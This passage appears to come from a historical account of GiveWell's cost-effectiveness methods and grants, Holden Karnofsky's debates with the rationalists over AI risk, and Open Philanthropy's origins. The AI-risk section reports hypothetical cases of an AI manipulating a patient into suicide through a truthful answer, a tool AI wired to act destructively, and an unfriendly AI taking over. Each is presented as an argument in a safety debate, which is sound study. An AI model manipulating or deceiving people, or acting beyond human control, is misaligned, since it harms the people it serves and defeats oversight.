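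The staff also have to estimate what would have happened without the grant, since another charity or a government might have bought the same nets. GiveWell has used a rough estimate that governments save one young child for every $12,254 of extra spending on programmes for under-fives, and that 45% of government health spending goes to such programmes. If a $1 million grant merely replaces government money, the government can spend that $1 million on other care, of which $450,000 reaches young children and saves about 37 of them. If the grant had paid for extra nets at $4,000 per life, it would have saved 250 lives. The estimate of what would have happened otherwise can therefore matter as much as the medical evidence.

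Some programmes save lives, while others raise incomes or prevent illness. To compare them, GiveWell assigns *moral weights*, numbers that express how much one outcome is worth relative to another. It then divides each programme's value per dollar by that of giving cash to very poor people.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that saving a young child's life is worth as much as doubling 100 people's incomes for a year, that nets save a life for $4,000, and that $400 in cash doubles one person's income for a year. Nets then produce the equivalent of one doubling for $40, which makes them ten times as cost-effective as cash. A donor who thinks a life is worth only 50 such doublings would conclude from the same evidence that nets are five times as cost-effective.

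GiveWell's real multiples are often in this range. A grant for nets in June 2024 scored about 11, and one in August 2025 scored 16. In 2026 GiveWell estimated that $10 million for contraceptives would provide 920,000 additional couple-years of protection at about $11 each, and gave the grant a score of 19. A couple-year is enough contraception for one couple for a year. No trial can establish how the value of a couple-year compares with that of a child's life, so the score depends heavily on the moral weights. An advantage of the method is that GiveWell writes the weights down, so anyone who disagrees can change them and see how the ranking changes.

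### Ninety-two million nets

In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant, $276 million to the Against Malaria Foundation for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Its previous largest was $96 million, to the same charity. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) estimates that 8.4% of children in the country die before their fifth birthday and that malaria contributes to about 56% of those deaths. On those figures, malaria contributes to the death of roughly one child in 21 before age five.

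The grant will buy 92 million nets for distribution from 2027 to 2029. In *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*, GiveWell estimates that about half of them would have reached people anyway, and that the additional 46 million will prevent about 67,000 deaths. That is one death prevented for every 690 or so additional nets, at a cost of about $4,100 each.

If every net had been additional, the same reasoning would give about 134,000 lives saved, at just over $2,000 each. If only a quarter were, it would give about 33,500, at more than $8,000 each. The $4,100 figure counts only this grant. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, a large international donor, is paying for much of the distribution, so the full cost per life saved is higher. Whether that matters depends on how much good the Global Fund's money would otherwise have done.

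GiveWell had misjudged this kind of question in the DRC before. It used to assume that only 5% of people would get nets from other sources, a figure it took from trials about 30 years old. In 2023, when its staff looked for flaws in their four leading recommendations ("red teaming"), malaria experts told them that far more people were getting nets through routine health services. The true share might be 25–50% among children under three. On its current list of mistakes, GiveWell says the higher share could have cut its estimate for the DRC by 15–30%. It has since raised the 5% figure in its calculations.

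For the 2026 grant, the staff tested their assumptions in two new ways. A recent national survey showed that malaria infections had fallen by about as much as they had predicted from past net campaigns. A Congolese firm also interviewed households and community leaders, whose accounts matched the records of nets delivered. These checks are valuable because neither depends on the charity's own reports. But they concern past campaigns, and this grant is nearly three times as large as any GiveWell had made before.

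The research also changed the timing of net campaigns. Most countries hand out nets every three years, but nets in the DRC last about 18 to 24 months, partly because of the climate. If a net lasts 21 months, a family is protected about 58% of the time when nets arrive every 36 months, and 88% when they arrive every 24. GiveWell is therefore paying for campaigns every two years in several provinces with a lot of malaria, and for research on whether the extra campaigns are worth their cost.

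### How far to trust the estimates

GiveWell's early estimates of the cost of saving a life were far too low. In December 2006 Karnofsky was excited to find that nets might save a life for $200, and the first charity GiveWell recommended, a month later, supposedly saved one for $50 by treating diarrhoea. Giving What We Can's *Finishing the fight*, which uses GiveWell's figures, puts the average for nets and malaria medicine at about $5,000. Fewer children die now and prices have risen, but most of the 25- to 100-fold gap comes from what the early estimates left out.

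Critics argue that a single number makes such estimates look more precise than they are. GiveWell's own researchers largely agree. They now gather new information on some finished grants and recalculate their cost-effectiveness, as GiveWell (2025) describes on its blog. One programme, which pays families small sums to have their children vaccinated, turned out to be twice as cost-effective as expected, partly because donors' dollars bought more in the local economy. Alex Cohen, who leads the work, said in GiveWell's webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (June 2026) that the estimates behind grant decisions are "pretty noisy".

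If a programme that scores 16 is really worth 8, it still does far more good than cash. But an estimate that can be wrong by a factor of two gives little reason to prefer a programme that scores 12 to one that scores 10.

The errors may also lean towards overestimates, because a funder who always picks the programmes with the highest scores will tend to pick those whose scores are too high by mistake. Several of the corrections on GiveWell's list fit this pattern. Staff may have overestimated vitamin A supplements by about 20% because they ignored the growing use of an antibiotic that saves some of the same children. They had also assumed that vaccination rates in parts of Nigeria would rise by about 1.5 percentage points a year without the payments to families, while some surveys suggested 5. Errors can also go the other way, as with the doubled result in the webinar.

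GiveWell had predicted that its red-teaming exercise would add between $5 million and $40 million of grants in 2024 and prevent a similar amount. According to GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, it added about $37 million and prevented about $20 million, out of roughly $340 million. The biggest cause was that staff used several sources for disease rates where they had previously relied on one.

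Some errors come from survey data. GiveWell researchers who followed surveyors in Uganda and Nigeria saw them working long days under time pressure, which can tempt them to skip remote households. Charities may miss the same households, so a survey that leaves them out can make a programme look better than it is. GiveWell now recommends tracking surveyors by GPS and rechecking a random sample of homes. Its staff have also trained an AI model to find errors in their calculations, under human supervision, but have had less success using AI to criticise their research.

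Deworming was the most disputed of GiveWell's recommendations. The pills are very cheap, and the case for them rests mainly on evidence that children who take them earn more as adults. Most of that evidence comes from one trial in Kenya, while reviews that combine many trials have found little effect on children's health or schooling. GiveWell knew the numbers were uncertain, having found an error in 2011 in the deworming estimate of a standard reference work on global health. It discounted the Kenyan result heavily but still recommended deworming charities, because even a small chance of a large rise in income could justify the low cost of the pills. The choice of Project B in the earlier example rests on the same reasoning, which a donor who wants to be sure of helping could reasonably reject.

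In 2018 GiveWell advised Good Ventures to give $10.4 million to one of these charities, Deworm the World. A spreadsheet error had made the sum $100,000 too high, and Deworm the World pointed this out. None of GiveWell's four top charities today specialises in deworming. Two fight malaria, one provides vitamin A and one pays families to vaccinate their children.

Outsiders can check such judgments only if GiveWell publishes them, and it has been slow to do so. The founders started GiveWell partly because foundations kept their research secret, yet since 2016 GiveWell has kept most of its own reviews of possible programmes in internal documents. It calls this a substantial failure. In November 2025, 22 grants still had no public explanation more than three months after approval, though GiveWell had published more explanations in eight months of 2025 than in all of 2024. When it announced the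 $276 million grant in August 2026, it had not finished the full report.

### Results and the aid cuts

GiveWell (2026) reported in August that it raised $616 million in its 2025 accounting year, which ran from February 2025 to January 2026. This was 49% more than the year before. It directed $427 million to work in 32 countries, and staff expect this money to save about 86,000 lives. They forecast that figure using the method described above, and the people saved can never be individually identified. The forecast covers only grants whose main aim was to prevent deaths, so dividing $427 million by 86,000 to get just under $5,000 per life overstates GiveWell's estimated cost of saving a life.

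According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, malaria programmes received 39% of the money, vaccination 12% and malnutrition treatment 9%. Only 3% went to programmes that raise incomes. By a slightly different count, GiveWell approved $418 million in 131 grants to 69 organisations, about twice as many organisations as the year before.

Part of the growth was a response to cuts in foreign aid, above all by the United States. Global aid fell by more than 20% in 2025, and Coefficient Giving (2026) cites a projection that health aid in 2030 will be more than 25% below its 2024 level. GiveWell said on its podcast that by December 2025 it had made nearly $50 million in grants to fill gaps left by the cuts.

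GiveWell usually estimates what other funders will do from what they did in earlier years, but the cuts made this unreliable because the largest funder changed course within weeks. GiveWell's December 2024 explanation of the $96 million grant for nets now includes a note that it does not account for the cuts. When a government withdraws, more of the nets a charity buys are ones that would not otherwise have been provided, so the same grant does more good. But nobody could tell which programmes the US government would later restore, and $50 million could replace only a tiny part of what countries had lost.

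GiveWell has also misjudged its own income. In late 2021 it predicted that it would raise $1 billion a year by 2025, and warned donors that it might not find enough good uses for the money. It corrected the forecast in mid-2022, but many donors still believed that it had more than it could spend. It had also hired researchers faster than fundraisers, so it found more good programmes than it could pay for.

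### Harms, politics and growth

The philosopher Leif Wenar argues that GiveWell takes too little account of the harm its recommended charities might do, and tells readers too little about it. One possible harm is to the rest of a country's health service. GiveWell usually funds vertical programmes, which deliver a single treatment. Nurses who spend a week handing out bed nets are not seeing other patients that week, and a charity that counts only nets will not notice the missed care.

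GiveWell concedes part of this. Its list of mistakes includes not examining how its focus on vertical programmes affects health systems and other essential care. It planned to publish its reasons for preferring such programmes and to invite criticism. In November 2025 it still described the wider problem of how programmes interact as ongoing. Its estimates therefore leave out this harm. The harm would have to be very large to cancel out the benefit of a programme that scores 16, but it could change the order of programmes with similar scores.

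A broader objection is that GiveWell treats the effects of poverty but not its causes. Commenting on the announcement of the grant for nets, a reader named Benjamin Binagwa wrote that lasting control of malaria would come from dealing with mosquito breeding sites, and that the money would achieve more there. Economists make a related argument that rich countries reduced child deaths mainly by growing wealthy and building clean water supplies and working health services.

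In 2024 about 4.3 million children under five died in low-income and lower-middle-income countries. GiveWell calculates that 87.5% of child deaths in poorer countries would not happen if children there died at the same rate as in rich ones. Applied to the 2024 deaths, that is about 3.8 million children. The 86,000 lives that GiveWell expected to save with a year's grants are about 2% of that number.

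It is hard to find something a donor could fund that would make a country's economy grow. GiveWell can say what a mosquito net costs and roughly how many deaths nets prevent, but nobody can make such estimates for a grant for economic reform. Such a grant might do nothing, or might do more good than all the nets together. GiveWell began to study policy work and scientific research through a project called GiveWell Labs. This became Open Philanthropy and separated from GiveWell in 2017, taking most of the work on politics with it. GiveWell kept the programmes whose results it could estimate, so a donor who believes that economic growth matters most has good reason to give elsewhere.

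### One donor, $4.5 billion

Much of GiveWell's expansion depends on Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, and in July 2026 it raised this to $1 billion. On 30 November it added $3.5 billion, with $1.5 billion for GiveWell's usual work in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028, according to Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*. The total for 2026 to 2028 is now $4.5 billion, an average of $1.5 billion a year, which is more than twice what GiveWell raised from all sources in 2025.

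GiveWell plans to spend at least $2.5 billion in new money on malaria between 2027 and 2032. It could not do this through the Against Malaria Foundation and Malaria Consortium alone, so it is turning to much larger partners. GiveWell and the Global Fund have created the Malaria Impact Accelerator, which will concentrate on a few badly affected countries and support only programmes that meet GiveWell's cost-effectiveness standard. The Global Fund's *Global Fund and GiveWell Join Forces to Accelerate Progress Against Malaria* (2026) announced a first payment of nearly $55 million, subject to a vote by its board in mid-December. Separately, GiveWell will give Gavi, an international alliance that supplies vaccines to poorer countries, up to $214 million for malaria vaccines.

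This much funding affects what GiveWell calls its bar, the lowest multiple of the cash benchmark at which it will fund a programme. If the best $300 million of opportunities score 16 and the next $700 million score 10, a funder with $1 billion does more good in total than one with $300 million, but less with each extra dollar. Reid accepts that more funding lowers the value of GiveWell's additional grants. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving expected $175 million to bring GiveWell's least effective grants roughly level with the lowest return it would accept from its own grants. Coefficient Giving is now committing several times that amount each year.

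Reid gives two reasons for spending sooner. First, Coefficient Giving expects far more money for global health in the coming years, from Good Ventures and other donors. As they fund the best opportunities, saving a life will become more expensive, so a dollar should do more now than later. Second, charities need time to hire staff and expand into new regions before they can use very large sums. The first reason depends on a forecast of how much donors will give, the kind of forecast GiveWell got wrong in 2021. The second holds even if the forecast is wrong, provided the money lasts long enough to keep the new staff employed.

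That proviso is the main risk of relying on one donor. Coefficient Giving (2026) put its share of the $276 million for nets in the DRC at $212 million, about 77%. Its support has only increased since December 2025, but a foundation that can multiply its support nearly sixfold in seven months can also cut it. If it did, charities that had expanded would have to lay people off, and countries that had planned campaigns around free nets would have to find another donor.

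The effect on GiveWell's independence is less clear. Coefficient Giving has promised to fund what GiveWell recommends, so GiveWell's staff still choose the programmes. They will have more control over the new malaria money, because GiveWell will receive it and make the grants itself, whereas Coefficient Giving used to make the grants on GiveWell's advice. But researchers who must find uses for billions of dollars in three years may be tempted to judge a doubtful programme too favourably, even if nobody pressures them. Coefficient Giving is also closer to GiveWell than an outside donor would be, since it began as a GiveWell project.

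GiveWell's published calculations offer some protection, because outsiders can see whether its estimates become more generous as the money grows. The rest of its support, which came from more than 35,000 donors in 2025, also helps. In previous years GiveWell let donors choose among three funds according to how much certainty they wanted. In late 2026 it advised them all to give to the All Grants Fund, which its staff can spend on whatever they judge best.

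## How GiveWell's founders met the rationalists, 2007 to 2016

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld met members of the rationalist community in 2007, the year they started GiveWell. Over the next nine years Karnofsky wrote about the community repeatedly, usually in public, and for most of that time he argued against giving it money. By 2016 he was ready to fund its projects through Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that began inside GiveWell.

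### First contacts

The charity club that became GiveWell started three months before Overcoming Bias, so its members cannot have got the idea from that blog. Karnofsky does not say in which month of 2007 he first met any rationalists. Rationalists could have commented on the business plan he and Hassenfeld published that April, but he never suggests that they did.

Karnofsky describes these meetings in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a long document he wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2016. He met Michael Vassar, later president of the Singularity Institute, and Carl Shulman, who wrote for Overcoming Bias. They told him about Yudkowsky's fear that a powerful AI would not share human values, and about Nick Bostrom's argument that reducing existential risk does more good than anything else. Karnofsky enjoyed Overcoming Bias and liked how these people argued, at length and without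 much politeness.

He was less impressed by what they had done. He thought they were hard to work with and tended to fail at fairly achievable things. Some at the institute thought they might build a general AI themselves, well ahead of everyone else. When he tried their arguments on friends, the usual reaction was that they "seem crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly". He got to know the group in his spare time, mostly in New York, and strongly doubted that he should change GiveWell's priorities because of it.

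Readers kept asking him about the Singularity Institute, and he answered on 29 June in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). He wrote that many people in the community around LessWrong thought critically about how to do as much good as possible, and that their values "overlap strongly with ours". He thought AI carried enormous risks and regretted that so many people laughed at the subject, but he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors.

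In the comments, a reader named Paul Crowley asked how any charity for people alive today could compete with even a small reduction in existential risk. Nick Beckstead, then a philosophy student, gave the example of a project with a one in ten million chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point. On average, the project would lower the risk by one in a billion, which would save about seven of the seven billion people then alive. Beckstead pointed out that a voter in an American swing state has a similar chance of deciding a presidential election, and few people call voting irrational for that reason.

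Karnofsky replied that he had no objection to small probabilities as such, and that he would pay to avert a one in a billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figures. He objected to calculations in which nobody had any real evidence for the probability, which he called cases of Pascal's Mugging. The name comes from a thought experiment of Yudkowsky's, in which a stranger demands money and threatens to kill an unimaginable number of people by magic if the victim refuses. The stranger can outweigh any doubt by naming a larger number, so a victim who goes by expected value alone has to pay.

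Beckstead thought people could often set a lower bound on a probability they could not estimate. He did not know how likely the copper market was to do really well in 30 years, but he was sure the chance was at least one in a thousand. Karnofsky would not set a lower bound on the institute's chance of success. He accepted that someone who felt confident it was above 0.01% would reach a different conclusion, so they disagreed more about the evidence than about the arithmetic.

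### Efficient charity on LessWrong

According to Karnofsky, articles about charity were rare on LessWrong before mid-2010, when a member posted one urging readers to give generously and effectively. That autumn a user called Roko was arguing with a friend who wanted to leave a promising career in management consulting for eco-tourism to make the world a better place. Roko could not find a good article to send the friend, so he asked LessWrong's users to write one. Another user offered a $100 prize, and Roko announced the result on 12 December in *$100 for the best article on efficient charty* (2010).

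In the winning contest essay, *Efficient Charity* (2010), Scott Alexander compares donors to a traveller preparing for an Arctic expedition on a small budget, who may not be able to afford a sleeping bag after buying the warmest parka. Another entry with the same title (2010) came from someone who disclosed having volunteered for GiveWell.

Karnofsky joined the discussion under Alexander's essay, introducing himself as a "frequent Less Wrong reader". He said GiveWell was better known on the site than the much larger Charity Navigator, and credited this to five people, including Vassar, Shulman and Anna Salamon. After one user brought up GiveWell's covert self-promotion of 2007, Karnofsky expressed regret and explained GiveWell's finances, and a reader then offered him the benefit of the doubt. So people connected with the Singularity Institute were recommending GiveWell to their friends at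 a time when GiveWell would not recommend the institute.

### Two conversations in 2011

Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and others at the institute in February 2011 and published his notes as Karnofsky (2011). The institute was spending about $500,000 a year and had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel. When Karnofsky asked whether substantially more money would let it do more, the staff said they had no immediate plans for more funding. This was enough reason for GiveWell not to send it new donors.

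Karnofsky told them that he accepted many of their controversial premises but doubted that they had the right team. He wanted achievements that outsiders could recognise, such as patents, or products for speech recognition or translation. The staff replied that publishing useful AI techniques might help someone else build a dangerous system. Withholding such work ruled out some of the evidence most likely to persuade an outsider that they could do the job.

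They suggested that he talk to Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, who had spent several days in the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas without finding one. The two spoke by phone in May, joined by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published the call and their emails. Tallinn put the probability of dying in an AI disaster in double digits and compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that nobody knew what the bomb looked like, so trying to defuse it might set it off. Karnofsky thought the work was like trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use.

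Karnofsky proposed by email an AI that would only make predictions and report them, much as Google Maps reports a route. Tallinn replied that this would be unstable, because anyone could connect the AI to a simple program that acted on its answers. For example, the program could repeatedly query the AI for data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, and then send it. Karnofsky agreed that the system would be enormously dangerous, but he worried more about a person using it to take over the world, and thought research on friendly AI would do little to prevent that.

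### The critique of May 2012

GiveWell had by then started GiveWell Labs to look at causes that its usual methods did not suit, so Karnofsky could no longer tell people that the Singularity Institute was outside its scope. Karnofsky (2012) explained on LessWrong why GiveWell still would not recommend the institute. He thought that withholding money would probably do more for the institute's mission than donating. Commenters on his draft included Hassenfeld, Amodei, Beckstead and Cari Tuna, whose foundation had recently become GiveWell's partner. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Holden Karnofsky*, the post became LessWrong's most upvoted article. The institute's own audience clearly wanted to read a careful case against it, though upvotes do not necessarily signal agreement.

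Karnofsky first summarised the institute's argument as he understood it. Within 20 to 100 years, someone may build a computer vastly more intelligent than people. It will probably have a utility function, a rule that scores possible states of the world, and people will not be able to stop it from pursuing the highest score. Most possible rules leave out what humans value, so someone needs to develop a theory of how to choose a "Friendly" one before the computer is built.

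His first objection was that even a machine built on such a theory would be extremely dangerous. He imagined that the institute had a formal argument that its AI was friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it. Even then, he put the chance of disaster above 90% if someone switched the AI on. The argument might contain a mistake, its definition of safety might be wrong, or the AI might have a flawed picture of the world that nobody noticed until the AI had changed a great deal. By the institute's own reasoning, even a small error would be fatal, and there would be no chance to experiment first.

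Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, agreed that friendly AI was hard and listed further ways it could go wrong. But he thought not trying was worse, because an AI built without a theory of friendliness would almost certainly be unfriendly. In his view, Karnofsky's objection therefore mattered only if Karnofsky could offer a safer approach.

### Tools and agents

Karnofsky distinguished between a *tool* and an *agent*. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data. A tool then explains the result to its user, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool, because it suggests a route and leaves the driver to decide. If the calculation and the action are separate steps in a program, programmers can leave out the action. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software could work this way and that advanced AI probably would too. A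 powerful tool could then help people work out how to build a safe agent. He was particularly bothered that the Singularity Institute had published almost nothing on the idea.

Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, to which Muehlhauser and Shulman contributed. He argued that the proposal sounded safe only because it was in English. A programmer would have to define mathematically what counts as a good explanation, and that definition could go wrong in the same ways as an agent's goal. In an example he borrowed from a LessWrong commenter, a patient asks how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The system answers, truthfully, that the patient will die soon whatever happens. It gives this answer because it predicts that the patient will then commit suicide, which removes the disease at no cost. If the programmer rewards good outcomes instead of accurate explanations,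 a lie may produce the outcome the system scores highest.

He also doubted that people could check a tool's advice. A chess computer can recommend a move, but its full reason is a search through billions of possible continuations. If a system recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, doctors would have to trust that the protein would fold correctly. He thought such a system would have to be more than a simple calculator. Researchers worked for about 30 years to find a program that could solve any position of a Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves, and a machine that improves on human answers to harder questions would need to do original research and write its own code.

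Yudkowsky also rejected the charge of neglect. He said that eminent AI researchers had proposed many solutions, and that tool AI was not the obvious one to any of those he named. Plenty of software already acts without human approval, including programs that trade shares or adjust a car's fuel mixture. He thought specialists in friendly AI would be needed to build either a tool or an agent safely, so the institute's work would not be wasted, though he did not claim that the two would be exactly as dangerous. Muehlhauser added that companies would have strong reasons to build agents because they would be more useful, and that even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh could still build an agent.

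Muehlhauser's prediction about incentives has held up well, since AI companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. Neither side in 2012 described how engineers would build these agents. Karnofsky's remedy required programmers to separate calculation from action, which is much harder in a neural network than in conventional software.

Karnofsky's third objection was that the institute's scenario combined too many specific assumptions, in particular a sudden jump to a general AI. He argued that if specialised programs improved gradually instead, people would have far better ways to study the problem by the time it became urgent. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be unimportant. Combined with his first estimate, this left less than a 1% chance that the institute's theory would both matter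 and work, even if nobody else built an AI first.

Muehlhauser replied that the case did not need a sudden jump. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks and might not do what people wanted. Research could improve the odds, but it might take a long time, so it should start now. This version is easier to defend but less specific, because someone could accept all of it and still doubt that this institute should do the research.

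### The institute's record and tiny chances

That doubt took up the second half of the critique. Karnofsky listed the institute's lack of impressive endorsements, its shortage of publications, and its habit of avoiding tests it could fail. Its staff and supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements to support this. He had read most of Yudkowsky's Sequences and agreed with nearly everything in them, but he said that enjoyable essays about good basketball players would not show that the writer could play. He was also disturbed by a theft of $118,803 in 2009, about 22% of that year's budget.

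Muehlhauser conceded much of this. He said that the institute hadn't tried very hard to get endorsements, and that its staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality. Two former employees had taken the money. The institute had won court judgments against both and recovered several thousand dollars, and at least three staff members now checked its accounts regularly. When Muehlhauser telephoned the institute's advisers after his appointment, most told him that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. He said the basic improvements he was making, such as a donor database and proper bookkeeping, came from *Nonprofits for Dummies*.

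He defended the time spent on essays and conferences, arguing that the institute had to attract several million dollars a year and mathematicians who cared about the problem before it could start a research team. He also disagreed with Karnofsky's advice that donors who cared about existential risk should put their money in a fund until a better organisation appeared, because he thought reforming the institute would be easier than starting again.

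Finally, Karnofsky rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of saving humanity would justify a donation. He had heard it from many supporters but acknowledged that the institute's leaders did not use it. They agreed with him that donors should support the institute only if its arguments were strong. Muehlhauser objected that Karnofsky had misjudged the chance, which the institute did not consider tiny.

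### What changed his mind

Karnofsky has said that his main mistake in 2012 was his explanation for the experts' silence. He assumed that any subject as important as the institute claimed would have a community of real experts. Because hardly any computer scientists endorsed the institute, he inferred that they knew of strong counterarguments and had not bothered to state them. His best guess was that they saw the difference between tools and agents.

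In 2013 GiveWell moved to San Francisco, where Karnofsky met more people who worked on machine learning. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the danger or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have a concrete reason to dismiss it. He also kept questioning the institute, and in October he asked who was doing what there, according to notes published by Open Philanthropy (2013). Yudkowsky said he needed to describe the open problems in friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps with a first draft on Facebook.

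Karnofsky and Yudkowsky still had very different views in a conversation recorded that January (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky 2014). Karnofsky preferred to discuss global catastrophes in general, without separating out those that might kill everyone. He said that the rapid progress since the Industrial Revolution was unusual and that nobody fully understood it, so any great disaster might end it for good. Yudkowsky replied that a disaster with a 90% chance of ruining the long-term future matters 90 times as much as one with a 1% chance. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but thought such probabilities were too uncertain to support sharp distinctions. Yudkowsky expected the future to depend on something without precedent, such as an AI that improves itself, while Karnofsky was thinking mainly about how present trends might continue or break down.

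Karnofsky's colleagues began a brief investigation of AI risk the same month. By June he suspected that researchers had neglected the problem without good reason. Then Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and found its message very similar to the institute's, though clearer, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it received much praise. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that aligning an AI's values with human ones was a real problem. Friends in the field said that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. None of the critics Karnofsky read made his argument about tools.

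A conference on the risks of AI in early 2015 settled the matter for him. He concluded from reports of the meeting that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist, though he thought the open letter that followed was too broadly worded to be a clear endorsement of Bostrom. He had also learned more about machine learning, and now thought that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, might make agents easier to build than tools. He also thought it would be hard to see how such systems reached their decisions.

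His view of the people changed along with his view of AI. In the 2016 Open Philanthropy document, he says the effective altruism community contained the closest thing GiveWell had to a natural "peer group", because its members shared the goal of doing as much good as possible. He mainly meant the circle he had first met in 2007, and he explicitly excluded people who had come to him as GiveWell donors. Shulman particularly impressed him with a critical reading of research that reminded him of GiveWell's. He also found that several causes the community favoured, including farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness, did well on Open Philanthropy's criteria.

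His ideas about how people achieve things had shifted too. In 2007 he thought progress came mainly from trying something, seeing what happened and adjusting. He later read about the history of philanthropy and science, and found that more successes had begun with abstract reasoning than he had expected. One of his examples was the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued from simple principles for ending slavery and giving women equal rights.

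### The doubts that remained

Karnofsky kept part of his old position. In 2016 he still thought that much of the community, including the people who impressed him most, paid too little attention to feedback from the real world. He objected to some of its ideas, organisations and members, and thought it too early to say how much it had accomplished. He thought it unwise to act on an argument just because it seemed logical and had no obvious flaw. He also rejected the claim that people who care about future generations cannot rationally give to GiveWell's top charities. He called his reasons for changing his mind "far from conclusive".

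This is Karnofsky's own account of his thinking, written after he had decided to fund work on AI and wanted to explain why. The documents from 2010 to 2014 confirm that he held the earlier views and gave much the same reasons for them at the time, but they are less help in establishing why he changed his mind. He was sharing a house with Beckstead, who had joined Open Philanthropy from Bostrom's institute in Oxford and was leading its grants to support the community. Karnofsky thought his changing social circle was a relatively minor factor, and he may be right, though people are poor judges of how much their friends affect their opinions.

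### Which way the influence ran

Two later staff members with close links to the rationalists found GiveWell first. Beckstead (2010), in *Giving Now vs Giving Later*, told GiveWell's mailing list that he had been reading it for about a year and a half, which means since about mid-2008, before LessWrong existed. Jonah Sinick, who became a research analyst at GiveWell in 2012, heard about it from a college friend in 2007 and again from Amodei in 2009. He began reading LessWrong in early 2010, when the same friend recommended some of Alexander's posts, and he says they appealed to him partly because he had been following GiveWell.

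Sinick learned at GiveWell to distrust any cost-effectiveness estimate that rests on a single line of evidence. Through LessWrong he made friends who shared his aims, including Beckstead and Shulman. Two people are too few to represent the whole staff, but their cases are a reason not to assume that a GiveWell employee who read LessWrong came from there.

Until 2012, GiveWell influenced the rationalists' giving more than they influenced its recommendations. They took up some of Karnofsky's time, and their growing interest in GiveWell was one reason he began to study the institute more seriously in 2011. His critique put public pressure on the institute to improve, though Muehlhauser had started his reforms before it appeared.

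The direction of influence changed between 2013 and 2015, when Karnofsky accepted the community's main argument about AI and came to trust some of its members' judgment. By then the two groups shared people, and their writing appeared together in books. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Handbook* (2015) reprinted essays by Yudkowsky and Alexander alongside others by Karnofsky and Hassenfeld. Of the four kinds of tie, GiveWell's is that of an organisation that joined later. The rationalists' influence was strongest in the part of GiveWell that became Open Philanthropy.

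## Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving is a grantmaker in San Francisco that chooses causes, finds projects and directs donors' money to them. It was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, which has no staff of its own. Coefficient Giving is the largest funder in effective altruism, and from 2016 to 2024 it also supported the main rationalist organisations.

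### From GiveWell Labs to a separate organisation

Tuna left her job as a reporter at *The Wall Street Journal* to work out how to give away the fortune Moskovitz had made from Facebook. In Stanford PACS's interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, she recalls that most people told the couple to follow their passions, which "didn't get us very far". They founded Good Ventures in 2011 and partnered with GiveWell instead of hiring their own researchers.

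GiveWell Labs, which looked beyond GiveWell's usual charities, began the same year. Good Ventures paid for its grants, beginning in 2012, and in 2014 the partners renamed the project the Open Philanthropy Project. "Open" meant that it would consider any cause and explain itself in public. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), for several years staff published notes on nearly every conversation they had with an expert and wrote about the possible drawbacks of people they had just hired.

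The project became independent in June 2017. GiveWell (2017) describes two organisations with separate staff, money and governing bodies, though Tuna sits on GiveWell's board and Elie Hassenfeld, GiveWell's chief executive, sits on Coefficient Giving's. Holden Karnofsky moved to the new organisation and left in April 2024. Alexander Berger now runs it.

Of the four kinds of tie, Open Philanthropy's is that of a spin-off, but its parent, GiveWell, was not a rationalist project. Rationalists influenced Open Philanthropy through its staff, above all through Karnofsky's change of mind about AI.

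### Choosing a cause

Open Philanthropy's founders thought that a donor's most important decision was which problem to work on, because the best charity working on a poorly chosen problem may achieve less than an average charity working on a well-chosen one. Staff compare problems by three criteria, which Coefficient Giving (2025) defines in its announcement of the new name. *Importance* is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. *Neglectedness* is how little philanthropic money it already attracts. *Tractability* is how much further progress philanthropic money could bring.

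Lead poisoning scores well on all three criteria. It damages children's brains, and Coefficient Giving attributes about a million deaths a year to it, similar to the toll of malaria or tuberculosis. Until 2024 philanthropists spent only $10–15 million a year on the problem, less than 1% of what went to either disease. An extra million dollars would have raised spending on lead by about 8%, but spending on malaria by less than 0.1%.

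Some of the evidence that lead exposure could be reduced came from Bangladesh, where a 2019 study found high levels of lead in turmeric. The country's food safety authority acted, and a follow-up study found that lead in people's blood had fallen by roughly 30%. This was one country and one source of lead, and regulators elsewhere may be less willing to act. But the case showed that lead levels could fall quickly without expensive new technology.

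In 2024 Open Philanthropy and eleven or so other funders committed $125 million to a Lead Exposure Action Fund. At their previous rate, philanthropists would have taken eight to twelve years to spend that much on lead. Tuna regrets that it took so long. Her staff had identified lead as a possible cause to fund in 2019 but decided to wait for more research, while children suffered irreversible harm.

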